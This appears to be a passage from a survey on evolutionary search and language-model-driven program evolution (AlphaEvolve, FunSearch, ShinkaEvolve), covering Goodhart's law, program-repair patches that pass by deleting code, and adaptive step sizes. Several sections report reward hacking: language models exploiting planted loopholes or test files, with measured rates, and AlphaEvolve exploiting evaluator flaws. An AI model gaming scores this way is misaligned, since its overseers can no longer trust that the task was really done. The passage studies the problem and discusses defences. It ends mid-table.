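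Adding tests changes the outcome:

| Output for the input 3 1 2 | In order? | Right length? | Same numbers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 1 2 (the original fault) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | Yes | No | No |
| 3 3 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 2 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the first two tests, the empty program no longer gets a full score, but a program that repeats the first number does. With all three, the empty program scores lower than the original, so selection works against it. Only the output 1 2 3 passes all three tests, but a program that always prints 1 2 3 would also pass unless the tests include other lists.

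Loopholes are often easier to reach because many designs can satisfy an incomplete description, and the intended ones may be relatively few and complicated. Deleting a function takes one edit, and making a tower taller takes one mutation. But the loophole isn't always the simpler solution. Sims's swimmers needed rapid, well-placed movements to gain their free energy, and the fault in Q\*bert appears only after the player finishes the first level in a particular way.

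### Goodhart's law

Economists call a version of this problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy. The usual version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The social scientist Donald Campbell made a similar point about the statistics governments use to judge social programmes.

Krcah's first score makes the law easy to see. If a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, the score is roughly

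score = h/2 + j,

where h is the creature's height and j is the height of its jump. Among creatures between 14 and 16 cm tall, height accounts for a difference of at most 1 cm, while jumps range from 0 to 7 cm. The score is then a good guide to jumping. But in a population with heights of up to a metre, a motionless tower scores 50 and the best 15 cm jumper scores 14.5. The formula is the same in both populations. Selection moves the search from the first kind of population to the second, because every taller body gets more offspring.

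Goodhart's law applies even when nobody is dishonest. People who distort a measure in a school or a bank usually know what they are doing, but Krcah's towers had no aims. The effect depends on how strongly someone optimizes the measure and how much the measure leaves out. A strong search still produced a good antenna for NASA because the score included most of the properties the mission needed.

### How much the anecdotes prove

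Lehman, Clune and Misevic gathered the stories by writing to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The people who submitted the chosen stories became co-authors, so most of the accounts are first-hand, and the organizers describe the collection as fact-checked. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims also offers a video with outtakes of his creatures' unplanned methods.

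The 32 stories in the collection show that the problem occurs in many unrelated systems, but not whether it affects one run in five or one in five thousand. Nobody counted the runs in which the best design did what its author wanted, and an uneventful success would not have been included. This selection could make the problem seem more common than it is. Unreported exploits could have the opposite effect, since researchers can't report an exploit they never noticed, and scientific papers usually describe only the final, repaired experiment.

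Details also change in the retelling. In another Q\*bert exploit, an evolved player repeatedly jumped to its death so that an enemy would follow. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, it lost a life each time but earned enough points from the enemy's death to gain another. According to the collection, which shares two of the original paper's three authors, the game did not count the jump as a lost life. The collection also makes Thompson's circuit sound more sensitive to temperature than it was. Neither discrepancy affects the main point of its story, but both are reasons to prefer the original papers for details.

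Surprise is a weak measure because it depends on what an experimenter expected. A careful researcher might have foreseen the falling towers. Lehman and colleagues answer that hindsight makes events look more predictable than they were, and ask readers to allow for this. That is fair, but it also means that readers can't check how surprising a result was. They suggest surveying researchers as a next step. An engineer would find it more useful to know how often a high-scoring design turns out to be wrong.

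Program repair has something close to such a number. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. Because of errors in the experiments, most of the patches did not pass the tests meant to validate them. The overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were incorrect and amounted to deleting part of the program. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete code. It produced at least as many patches that passed the tests as the earlier systems, and more correct ones. Results like the empty list were therefore typical of what the search found on these programs.

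Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), who created GenProg, partly defend it in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*. They accept that tests describe only part of what a program should do, but argue that comparing every patch with the developer's own repair is too strict. One GenProg patch removed a faulty loop from OpenLDAP, a directory server, and as a side effect limited a request code to 127 values. The server defines only 30, so users would never notice. When a program has a dangerous security hole and nobody is available to fix it, deleting a little-used function may even be the right decision. How bad a patch is therefore depends partly on who will use the patched program and for what.

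### Repairs and their limits

The simplest precaution is to vary the tests. Ellefsen and colleagues averaged each network's performance over four random lifetimes during evolution, and over 80 when they assessed the final networks. Thompson used five chips for the same reason. Varying the tests takes more computing, since four lifetimes take four times as long as one. It also covers only the conditions that someone thought to vary. From the beginning, Ellefsen's team had randomized which foods were poisonous, but the pattern was in the order of the foods.

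Researchers can also reserve some tests and apply them only to the finished design. In program repair, they add automatically generated tests and large numbers of random inputs. These checks detect a design that only passes the tests used in the search, but they don't guide the search toward a better one. If people keep rerunning the search until a design passes the reserved tests, those tests have become part of the score.

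Watching the designs work catches many failures that the scores don't show. Krcah's results looked like a tenfold improvement until he saw the poles tumbling, and Lehman and colleagues advise everyone who evolves designs in simulation to look at them regularly. However, a person can watch only a few designs and may need expert knowledge to see what is wrong, as the geologists did. People can also suspect a fault where there is none. Babak Hodjat's team evolved a set of rules for routing a signal that seemed too small to work, and assumed the scoring was faulty. They checked every possible case and found that the rules were correct. The set could be so small because it relied on the order in which the system applied the rules.

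Researchers usually respond to an exploit by repairing the score or the simulator and running the search again. This often works, as it did with Sims's walkers, but they can't be sure how many rounds it will take. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The first search put all the atoms at the same point in space, which the physicists' energy model did not rule out. They corrected the model, and the second search found low-energy results that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration. A repair can also exclude good designs. Cheney's minimum size eliminated the vibrating robots, but it would also have eliminated a small robot that really walked.

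Designers can find some loopholes before running the search. Weimer suggests asking of every test whether it would pass a program that is empty, loops forever or always crashes. Each question takes moments to answer, and asking the first would have revealed the flaw in the sorting test. He also says that a repair is only as good as the weaker of the technique and the tests. A stronger search won't make up for a weak score, and may find its loopholes sooner.

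### Reward hacking in trained networks

Lehman and colleagues connect their cases to *reward hacking*, a problem in AI safety. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. That definition would also fit Krcah's towers, though the vocabulary is different.

The setting is usually reinforcement learning, where training adjusts a network to earn more reward. As in evolution, the learner's only information about success is the reward, and some loopholes are easier to reach than others. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes 21 games with planted loopholes. Even among the planted logical bugs, language models exploited some much more often than others.

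The main technical difference is in how changes arise. Instead of trying random changes, gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, calculates how to adjust all of a single network's numbers at once so that the expected reward rises. The boundary is less sharp than it sounds. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared their method with an evolution strategy from OpenAI that combines its random changes into one step,

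g = (1/(σλ)) · (r₁ε₁ + r₂ε₂ + … + r_λε_λ),

where εᵢ is a random change, rᵢ is the rank of the score it led to, σ sets the size of the changes and λ is their number. The sum points roughly in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and they note that it closely resembles a standard reinforcement-learning method. Replacing mutation with gradients therefore does not remove the problem. It changes how quickly, and by what route, a search arrives at a loophole.

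Other differences matter more in practice. An evolved tower serves one purpose and its designer can throw it away, but a language model uses the same numbers for thousands of tasks, so a habit rewarded on one task may appear on another. A language model was also trained on a lot of text about software and tests. If it can open the test files, it may find a shortcut in them, whereas GenProg could find one only through a chance edit.

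The reward may come from a trained network, which adds a source of error that Sims did not have. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight such reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in only 68% to 84% of the pairs.

Training one network gradually makes the problem easier to catch early. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) counts an attempt as a hack if it scores at least 0.8 on the training reward and less than 0.1 on the true one. A measure based on probing the network directly rose about 40 training steps before hacking became frequent. That measure would be harder to apply to a population in which the loophole first appears in a single mutant.

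Studies of reward hacking in language models also report how often it happens, which the anecdotes about evolutionary algorithms do not. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave language models tasks that involve using software tools and recorded how often they used an exploit. The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests that optimizing for reward increased the behaviour, but the comparison covers only one pair of models on one set of tasks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that violations on five agent benchmarks generally rose from one release to the next, until GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 reversed the trend. However, the runs did not all have the same access to the internet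 and to earlier versions of the code, where a model could look for the answers.

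## Language models as the source of variation

Since 2023, researchers have built evolutionary systems in which a language model makes the changes. Each candidate is a computer program. The model reads a few of the better programs and writes a new version, and an *evaluator* runs that version and scores it. The evaluator serves as the fitness function, and selection still depends on the score. Using a language model affects how large a useful change can be, how much computation each change takes, and which programs the search tries.

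### What an informed edit changes

Most random changes to a program's text break it. Genetic programming avoids this by swapping whole branches of a tree, but someone has to design those operations. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) point out in *AlphaEvolve* that handwritten operators may miss important features of a field, and that a language model removes the need to list the allowed mutations in advance.

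Their example starts with a program that trains a network to classify images. The model's edit includes a comment that the network is small, expands it from three blocks to six, and switches to a training method that discourages very large values. The new blocks have to fit together, so a random search would have to make several matching changes at once. For bit strings, changing m particular bits together took about e·n^m evaluations. A language model trained on many such programs can make all the changes in one edit.

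But each edit is expensive. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, got 25 to 40 new programs per dollar from one such system. At that price, the roughly 1,070 evaluations that the (1+1) algorithm needs for 100-bit OneMax would cost about $27 to $43. Informed edits can also fail. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, reports that 75% of attempts to generate code failed on harder optimization problems.

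Language models also strongly favour the kinds of program they have seen before, whereas standard bitwise mutation can in principle turn any string into any other. Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TurboEvolve*, note that separate calls with similar prompts can return near-duplicates, because no call has access to the others' answers. Their system prompts the model for several different programs in one reply. It increases the number after three rounds in a row have added nothing to the archive, and reduces it after three in a row have each added something.

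Programs that look different may still contain the same idea. In *SEAEVO*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe how this can reinforce itself when high-scoring programs go into the prompts, the model writes more of the same kind, and other approaches get little exposure. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026), searching for mathematical grids in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, found that some candidates relied too heavily on random search, so they explicitly discouraged it.

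Mixing models is one way to counter such habits. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) found that runs with only the strongest models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. They suggest that weaker models usually produce worse ideas but add variety. On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one but cost 15 to 30 times less per token. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions.

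### FunSearch and its successor

*Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) counts Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) among the first systems to use a language model to get results on open problems. FunSearch beat the best known bounds for *cap sets* (sets of points with no three in a line) by evolving programs that built large ones. It also found better rules for bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible.

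FunSearch evolved a single short function. It divided its population of programs into separate groups called islands, periodically emptied the worst ones, and refilled them from the others. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, cites a figure of two million programs for one mathematical construction, at a cost of $800 to $1,400.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, kept this basic design and relaxed most of its limits. The comparison below is by Novikov and colleagues, who built AlphaEvolve.

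| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What evolves | One Python function of 10 to 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to test one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines at once |
| Programs per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | None | Better results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, scores, instructions and background reading |

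### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

A user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator. The starting program can be very crude, as long as it runs. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. **Draw programs from the database.** The database holds earlier programs with their scores. The system takes one as the parent and a few others as inspiration.
2. **Build a prompt.** The prompt contains these programs, their scores, and instructions for proposing a change. In the image example, the parent classified 86.2% of the images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%. The user can add equations, advice or whole papers.
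3. **Ask for an edit.** The model usually returns pairs of passages, each with a piece of the parent's code and its replacement. For very short programs, it can write the whole thing again.
4. **Apply the edit** to produce the child program.
5. **Score the child.** The evaluator starts with small, easy tests, and only children that do well go on to the harder ones. A child can have several scores, and a second language model can grade qualities that are hard to measure, such as simplicity.
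6. **Store the child** with its scores, so that later prompts can include it.

The database combines islands with a method based on MAP-Elites, the grid that keeps the best design of each kind. Many cycles run at once, so there are no distinct generations. The first version used two Gemini models, a fast one to produce many candidates and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. The extra programs in the prompt partly replace crossover, since the model can combine ideas from several of them without splicing their text.

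For many mathematical problems, each candidate is a program that searches for a good construction, rather than the construction itself. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve the best construction found so far, and is scored on the quality of the construction it returns. One slow call to a language model can thus start millions of quick trials. Georgiev and colleagues found that early programs tended to make large improvements to crude constructions, while later programs tended to refine good ones.

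### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices, which are square grids of numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen found how to multiply 2 by 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so applying Strassen's method twice takes 7 × 7, or 49, one more than AlphaEvolve's method.

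This record has a precise scope, because other methods already used fewer than 49 multiplications under different assumptions.

| Method | Multiplications | Which entries | Works on blocks too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strassen, applied twice | 49 | Any field, including real and complex numbers | Yes |
| Winograd (1968) | 48 | Numbers for which ab = ba | No |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | 47 | Only 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |
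| AlphaEvolve (2025) | 48 | Complex numbers, including real ones | Yes |

Shmuel Winograd's method uses the identity

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The right side has three products instead of two, but x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix and y₁y₂ only on a column of the second, so the method can calculate them once and reuse them. The 16 entries of the answer need two products each, and the rows and columns need another 16 in total, which makes 48. The identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂. This holds for numbers but not for matrices, so the method fails if the entries are themselves blocks of a larger matrix.

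A method that works on blocks can multiply matrices of any size by splitting them repeatedly. With 49 multiplications, the work for n by n matrices grows roughly as n^2.807, and with 48 as n^2.792. For 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, that is about 10% fewer multiplications. The new method uses complex numbers even when the matrices are real, and a complex multiplication normally takes at least three real ones, so the method saves nothing on real matrices of practical size and is mainly of mathematical interest.

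AlphaEvolve found the 48 products by evolving a numerical search program rather than writing them out directly. It started from a standard program that adjusts a trial solution step by step to reduce its error. The evaluator ran each version from many random starting points and recorded the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The second measure gave credit for progress even when the lowest number stayed the same, much as OneMax, unlike Needle, gives credit for partial solutions. The evaluator also rounded every coefficient to a whole or half number, so an approximate solution could not count.

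Novikov and colleagues show one set of changes that took 15 successive mutations, in which the language model added random noise, a penalty for large values, and a term that pulled coefficients towards integers and half-integers. The search lowered the record number of multiplications for 14 sizes of matrix product, but it only matched the existing records of 23 for 3 by 3 matrices and 93 for 5 by 5 matrices.

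### Problems from mathematics

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best construction known on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the constructions it matched were probably already the best possible. The company reported these figures itself, but it published the constructions, so anyone can check the improvements.

The improvements were often small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a way for 593 spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. It lowered the bound on a problem posed by Paul Erdős from 0.380926 to 0.380924. On a problem about sums and differences of sets, it raised the bound from 1.1446 to 1.1584. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems and advised on how to formulate them.

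Georgiev and colleagues, including both mathematicians, later tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and described its failures as well as its successes. It rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most, and they think AlphaEvolve's main advantage is that it lets one team try many problems.

The user's knowledge made a large difference to AlphaEvolve's results. One experiment looked for the smallest possible Nikodym sets in a plane of q² points. For every point of the plane, such a set must contain all the other points of some line through it. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of q·log q points. The team then told it only that leaving out about q^1.5 was possible. It immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and eventually reached the known bound.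 In the team's experience, AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem.

### Results at Google

Google also uses AlphaEvolve for engineering, where the evolved program is often short enough to read. One example is a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processors that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. The job goes to the machine with the highest score on

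score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 20 processors and 40 GB free scores −2.2, and one with 4 processors and 8 GB free scores −3. A machine with 4 processors and 40 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would use half of the machine's free processors but only a tenth of its free memory. The remaining memory might then be unusable by later jobs. Google reports that the rule recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources on average. It tested the rule on data that the search had not used, then measured this figure after deployment.

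Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* report (May 2026) lists many more uses. The figures below come from the company, and the last two concern its customers.

| Use | Reported result |
| --- | --- |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning flows in a power grid | Usable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
| Circuits for a quantum processor | Error ten times lower |
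| Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus writing to storage |
| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient |
| Training a model at Klarna | Twice as fast |

These figures show that the method is widely used, but readers can learn little from them about how often it succeeds, because the report leaves out failed attempts. It also does not show what the same engineers would have achieved with another method in the same time.

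In the report, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says that AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of the company's AI chips. He does not describe the circuit or measure its benefit. A year earlier, Novikov and colleagues had described how AlphaEvolve rewrote part of an arithmetic circuit to remove unnecessary bits, a change Google planned to include in a coming chip. If Dean meant that circuit, the gain was modest, because the standard software for turning circuit code into hardware independently produced the same saving.

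The change was easy to accept because AlphaEvolve wrote it in Verilog, the language that chip designers use, so they could read it and check that it was correct. Thompson's tone discriminator did not have this advantage. Google also used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of the Gemini models that AlphaEvolve runs on (see the next section).

### Open-source versions

AlphaEvolve's code is private, but programmers outside Google soon wrote similar systems, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and CodeEvolve. Smith reports that ShinkaEvolve reached record results on several tasks with as few as 150 programs, and that CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of nine problems.

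Bhan and colleagues used OpenEvolve to study how many 1s fit in a grid if no three rows and three columns may meet in nine 1s. Any valid grid proves that at least as many 1s fit as it contains. For three sizes, the search found grids that reached the known upper limit, so the exact answers are 116 for 11 by 21, 121 for 11 by 22, and 132 for 12 by 22. The search also gave lower bounds for 41 other sizes, which cost about $15 to $30 per size. The researchers knew of no earlier lower bounds for these sizes. When they tested the search on seven sizes with known answers, it found a best possible grid for four.

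Each program produced two grids. The first earned points for its 1s only if it broke no rule. The second could break rules, and earned a little credit for breaking them less often than a random grid would, so the search could improve through nearly valid grids. Two of the seven programs that reached the known limits did little more than print a finished grid, so they contain no method for finding others.

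### How much the evolution contributes

Such a system's good results could come mainly from the language model, with selection and the archive adding little. Novikov and colleagues tested this by removing parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, on matrix multiplication and the sphere problem. One version had no evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time. Others had no background in the prompt or used only a small model. Every removal made the results significantly worse, but they ran each version only three times and reported the results as curves without exact figures. The version without evolution is also a weak comparison, because it can't learn from earlier attempts.

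Gideoni and colleagues set a harder test. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method and problem. The first asks the model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds, and each prompt includes a random selection of programs from the previous round that ran without errors. Neither gives high-scoring programs a better chance of being used again. These are six of the nine results:

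| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Samples in rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
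| Spheres in 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so some of these differences may be luck. Bias against ShinkaEvolve is unlikely, because one of the researchers works at Sakana AI, the company that created it. AlphaEvolve is in the table only for reference. It probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice, which may explain its lead on the sphere problem.

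The way people set up the problem affected the results more than the search method did. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published circle packing in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On the uncertainty inequality, all the methods lowered the earlier bound of 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all the methods they ran lowered the bound further to 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

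Sander's circle-packing program kept a single solver instead of a population. Each round, a language model rewrote the solver once, and the program kept the new version only if it scored higher. This is close to the (1+1) algorithm, except that the prompt also listed the last 12 ideas and their results. The program set records for ten different numbers of circles in one night on a home computer, for $27.72.

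The starting solver had already beaten all ten old records before the model changed anything, and it accounts for at least three-quarters of the gain over them. This shows that the old records were easy to beat. Over 12 test cases, the loop's 14 rounds of rewriting then raised the total score by about 1%, from 59.39 to 59.98. Nearly all of that increase came in the first five rounds, which cost less than $5.

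Smith tried to replace evolution with the scientific method. A model had to state a hypothesis, predict a result, write the code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When it got stuck, a second copy of the same model suggested a completely different view of the problem. The resulting algorithm for finding short recurring patterns in DNA averaged 0.842 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool.

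Smith then published a test plan and followed it to check whether the procedure was responsible for the results. Seven of ten versions of the loop did no better than choosing the best of many independent attempts. The full procedure did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as much text. The best version was a simple loop whose prompt contained only the problem, the required format and the last attempt. Smith concludes that such systems mostly sample what the model has already learned and select the best of it, and that AlphaEvolve's designers were right to rely on populations and outside selection. The results are stronger evidence for selection than for populations, because the best loop had no population.

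These findings make sense because cumulative selection is essential only when a single guess is almost certain to fail. If a model writes an excellent program once in every hundred tries, 300 independent tries have about a 95% chance of producing at least one, and keeping an archive of partial successes helps little. Evolution should matter more when a solution needs many successive improvements, as AlphaEvolve's matrix search apparently did. As models get better at writing good programs on the first attempt, fewer problems will need those successive improvements.

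Some results favour a more elaborate search. Luo and colleagues gave existing systems a written description of each program's strategy and used it to steer the model away from exhausted ideas. This improved scores on four problems in computer systems by an average of 20.6%. Yang and colleagues also report better results than simpler versions achieved at the same cost. Both teams were testing their own systems, but their work suggests that a more elaborate search is useful when a problem has several distinct approaches.

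### Loopholes in the evaluator

Language models do not prevent the failures described in the last section. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. Some evaluators had to check that a function was positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points. The function cos(200πx), for instance, equals 1 at every multiple of 0.01 and −1 halfway between them, so it would pass a check at those multiples. AlphaEvolve also exploited the mistakes of cheap language models used in some setups.

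They also found that an accurate score could still guide the search badly. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that every pair touches. Counting touching pairs gives no credit for bringing two cylinders closer together. A score based on the distances between them made the search faster and more successful.

Several teams have made their evaluators harder to fool. Sander's checker allows no overlap between circles, however slight, and shares no code with the solver. The rule for Google's data centres can only rank machines that the existing system has approved for a job, so even a bad rule cannot assign a job to a machine that can't run it. When AlphaEvolve edited the low-level code of a language model's attention calculation, the evaluator compared the edited code's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct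 for all inputs.

Chance can mislead the search even when the evaluator's logic is sound. If the scores of 100 equally good programs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will be about 7.5 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for better ways to combine several calls to a language model on competition mathematics. The searches scored each candidate on only three passes through the questions. On new questions, the chosen programs did much worse, and all scored below a simple majority vote among several answers. With three passes, the best independently sampled program seemed to outperform ShinkaEvolve's, but with ten there was no clear difference.

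### Models that solve the problem directly

In 2026, language models began to solve famous problems without being part of an evolutionary search. The clearest comparison with evolutionary search involves the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, which is the smallest power for which the work of multiplying n by n matrices grows roughly as n^ω. Since 1990, researchers using a technique called the laser method had lowered the upper bound on ω only from about 2.376 to 2.371339.

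Bounding the matrix multiplication exponent suited evolution because it can be treated as a numerical optimization problem in which any valid solution proves a bound. In August 2026, Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, lowered the bound to 2.371177. They first designed a faster optimizer, which could adjust about 7 million numbers instead of 25,000. AlphaEvolve then rewrote that optimizer repeatedly. Each version started from the best solution its parent had found and ran for about five hours. The human design supplied about 60% of the improvement and AlphaEvolve about 40%. The researchers expected larger gains to need new mathematical ideas.

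Those ideas came within about two months, from a different kind of system. In October, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25, an improvement about 750 times as large as the one in August. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) explains that the proof starts from identities for multiplying polynomials, and gives an explicit algorithm that reaches the same bound. The algorithm is useless in practice because its advantage appears only for enormous matrices.

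On November 24, OpenAI announced a proof that ω cannot be lower than 9/4 either, which would settle its value. According to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026), the computer-checked version of the proof covers only calculations without division. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI credits an unnamed internal model with these papers, and that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims ω is 2 instead. An evolutionary search for better algorithms could not have produced the lower-bound proof, because it can only find examples and a lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. Georgiev and colleagues had already noted this limitation, and for many of their 67 problems AlphaEvolve could work on only one of the two bounds.

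Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* describes how, in May 2026, a plain query to a chatbot settled a geometry conjecture open for 80 years. In August, OpenAI announced solutions, for under $2,000 each, to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

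Evolutionary systems still suit problems where a program can measure small improvements, such as the speed of a piece of code or the density of a packing, and they can cost as little as $20 or $30 per problem. Mathematicians also use them to prepare for a proof. In Google DeepMind's 2026 report, Tao says that he can now quickly test a possible inequality for counterexamples, which improves his intuition and makes rigorous proofs easier to find. Georgiev and colleagues used AI for the proof as well, in a problem about Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, and a reasoning model called Deep Think proved that it works and derived a formula for its size. AlphaProof then turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

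## How far the search can improve itself, and what people still supply

AlphaEvolve improves programs through a search that engineers at Google designed. For decades, researchers have tried to hand over parts of this design work to the search itself. The easiest part to hand over is a single number, such as the size of a mutation.

### Tuning the size of a step

On a smooth bowl, the best step size shrinks as the search approaches the optimum. Rechenberg's *one-fifth rule* increases the step size σ when more than one in five mutations improve the design and reduces it when fewer do. This works because very short random steps on a smooth slope succeed about half the time but gain almost nothing, while very long ones overshoot and almost never succeed. Rechenberg calculated that progress is fastest at a success rate of about 27% on a bowl and 18% in a narrow corridor, and he chose one in five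 as a compromise.

One version of the rule multiplies σ by 1.2 after each success and divides it by the fourth root of 1.2, about 1.05, after each failure. One success and four failures cancel out, so σ settles where one mutation in five succeeds. The rule fails when something other than step size makes mutations unsuccessful. On a sharp ridge, most directions lead down however short the step is, so σ keeps shrinking and the search can stall far from the top.

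Schwefel's self-adaptation adjusts the mutation step size, σ, without counting successes. It multiplies each child's inherited σ by the random factor exp(τN), where N is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A common choice for τ is about 1/√n, where n is the number of variables, so with 100 variables σ typically changes by about 10% per generation. If the program changed σ only after mutating the child, the child's score would depend on its parent's σ, and selection would favour the wrong value.

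In *CMA-ES with Two-Point Step-Size Adaptation*, Hansen (2008) argues that self-adaptation does not reach the best step size, particularly in large populations. His alternative tests a shorter and a longer version of the last move and adjusts the step size towards the better one, which requires two extra evaluations per generation.

In their simplest form, all these methods use the same step size in every direction. Suppose the aim is to minimize x² + 10,000y², a valley 100 times as long as it is wide. Steps short enough for the width make very slow progress along the length. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) calls the most popular and efficient evolution strategy, learns the shape of the valley as it goes. In outline, each generation has four steps:

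1. Draw new designs from a bell-shaped cloud, m + σ·N(0, C), where m is the centre, σ the overall size and the matrix C the shape.
2. Score them, and move m to a weighted average of the best.
3. Change C so that the cloud stretches in the directions of recent successful moves.
4. Lengthen or shorten σ by comparing the recent path of m with a random one.

*A parallel implementation of the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy* (2018) explains the last step. Ten steps of length 1 in unrelated directions end about √10, or 3.2, from where they started. If m has moved much farther than that, the steps point the same way, and a few longer ones would cover the same distance. If it has moved less, the steps are cancelling one another out and should be shorter.

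In the example, the cloud gradually becomes a long ellipse that fits the valley. With 100 variables, C contains 5,050 separate numbers, and the search learns all of them from the order of the scores. People still choose the learning rates and weights in the update formulas. The method in the 2014 paper also adapts some of these during the run, but that requires another procedure with its own settings.

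### Mutation rates that fall too low

Self-adaptation works for step sizes because their effect on scores appears quickly. A child with a badly chosen step size usually scores poorly itself. The benefits of a high mutation rate, however, may take hundreds of generations to appear. *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic and colleagues, 2008) found that selection sets the rate badly in such cases.

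In Avida, a digital world of self-copying programs, researchers first ran populations at 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per genome per generation, for about 15,000 generations. A rate of about 4.6 gave the highest final fitness. Then they let the rate evolve, with each organism passing on its own rate, sometimes slightly changed. In populations that started at 10, the rate fell past the best value and ended far below it. In those that started at 0.001, the rate rose for a while but stayed more than 100 times lower than the best value.

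| Mutation rate | Average final fitness (logarithmic scale) |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed at the best value | 14.45 |
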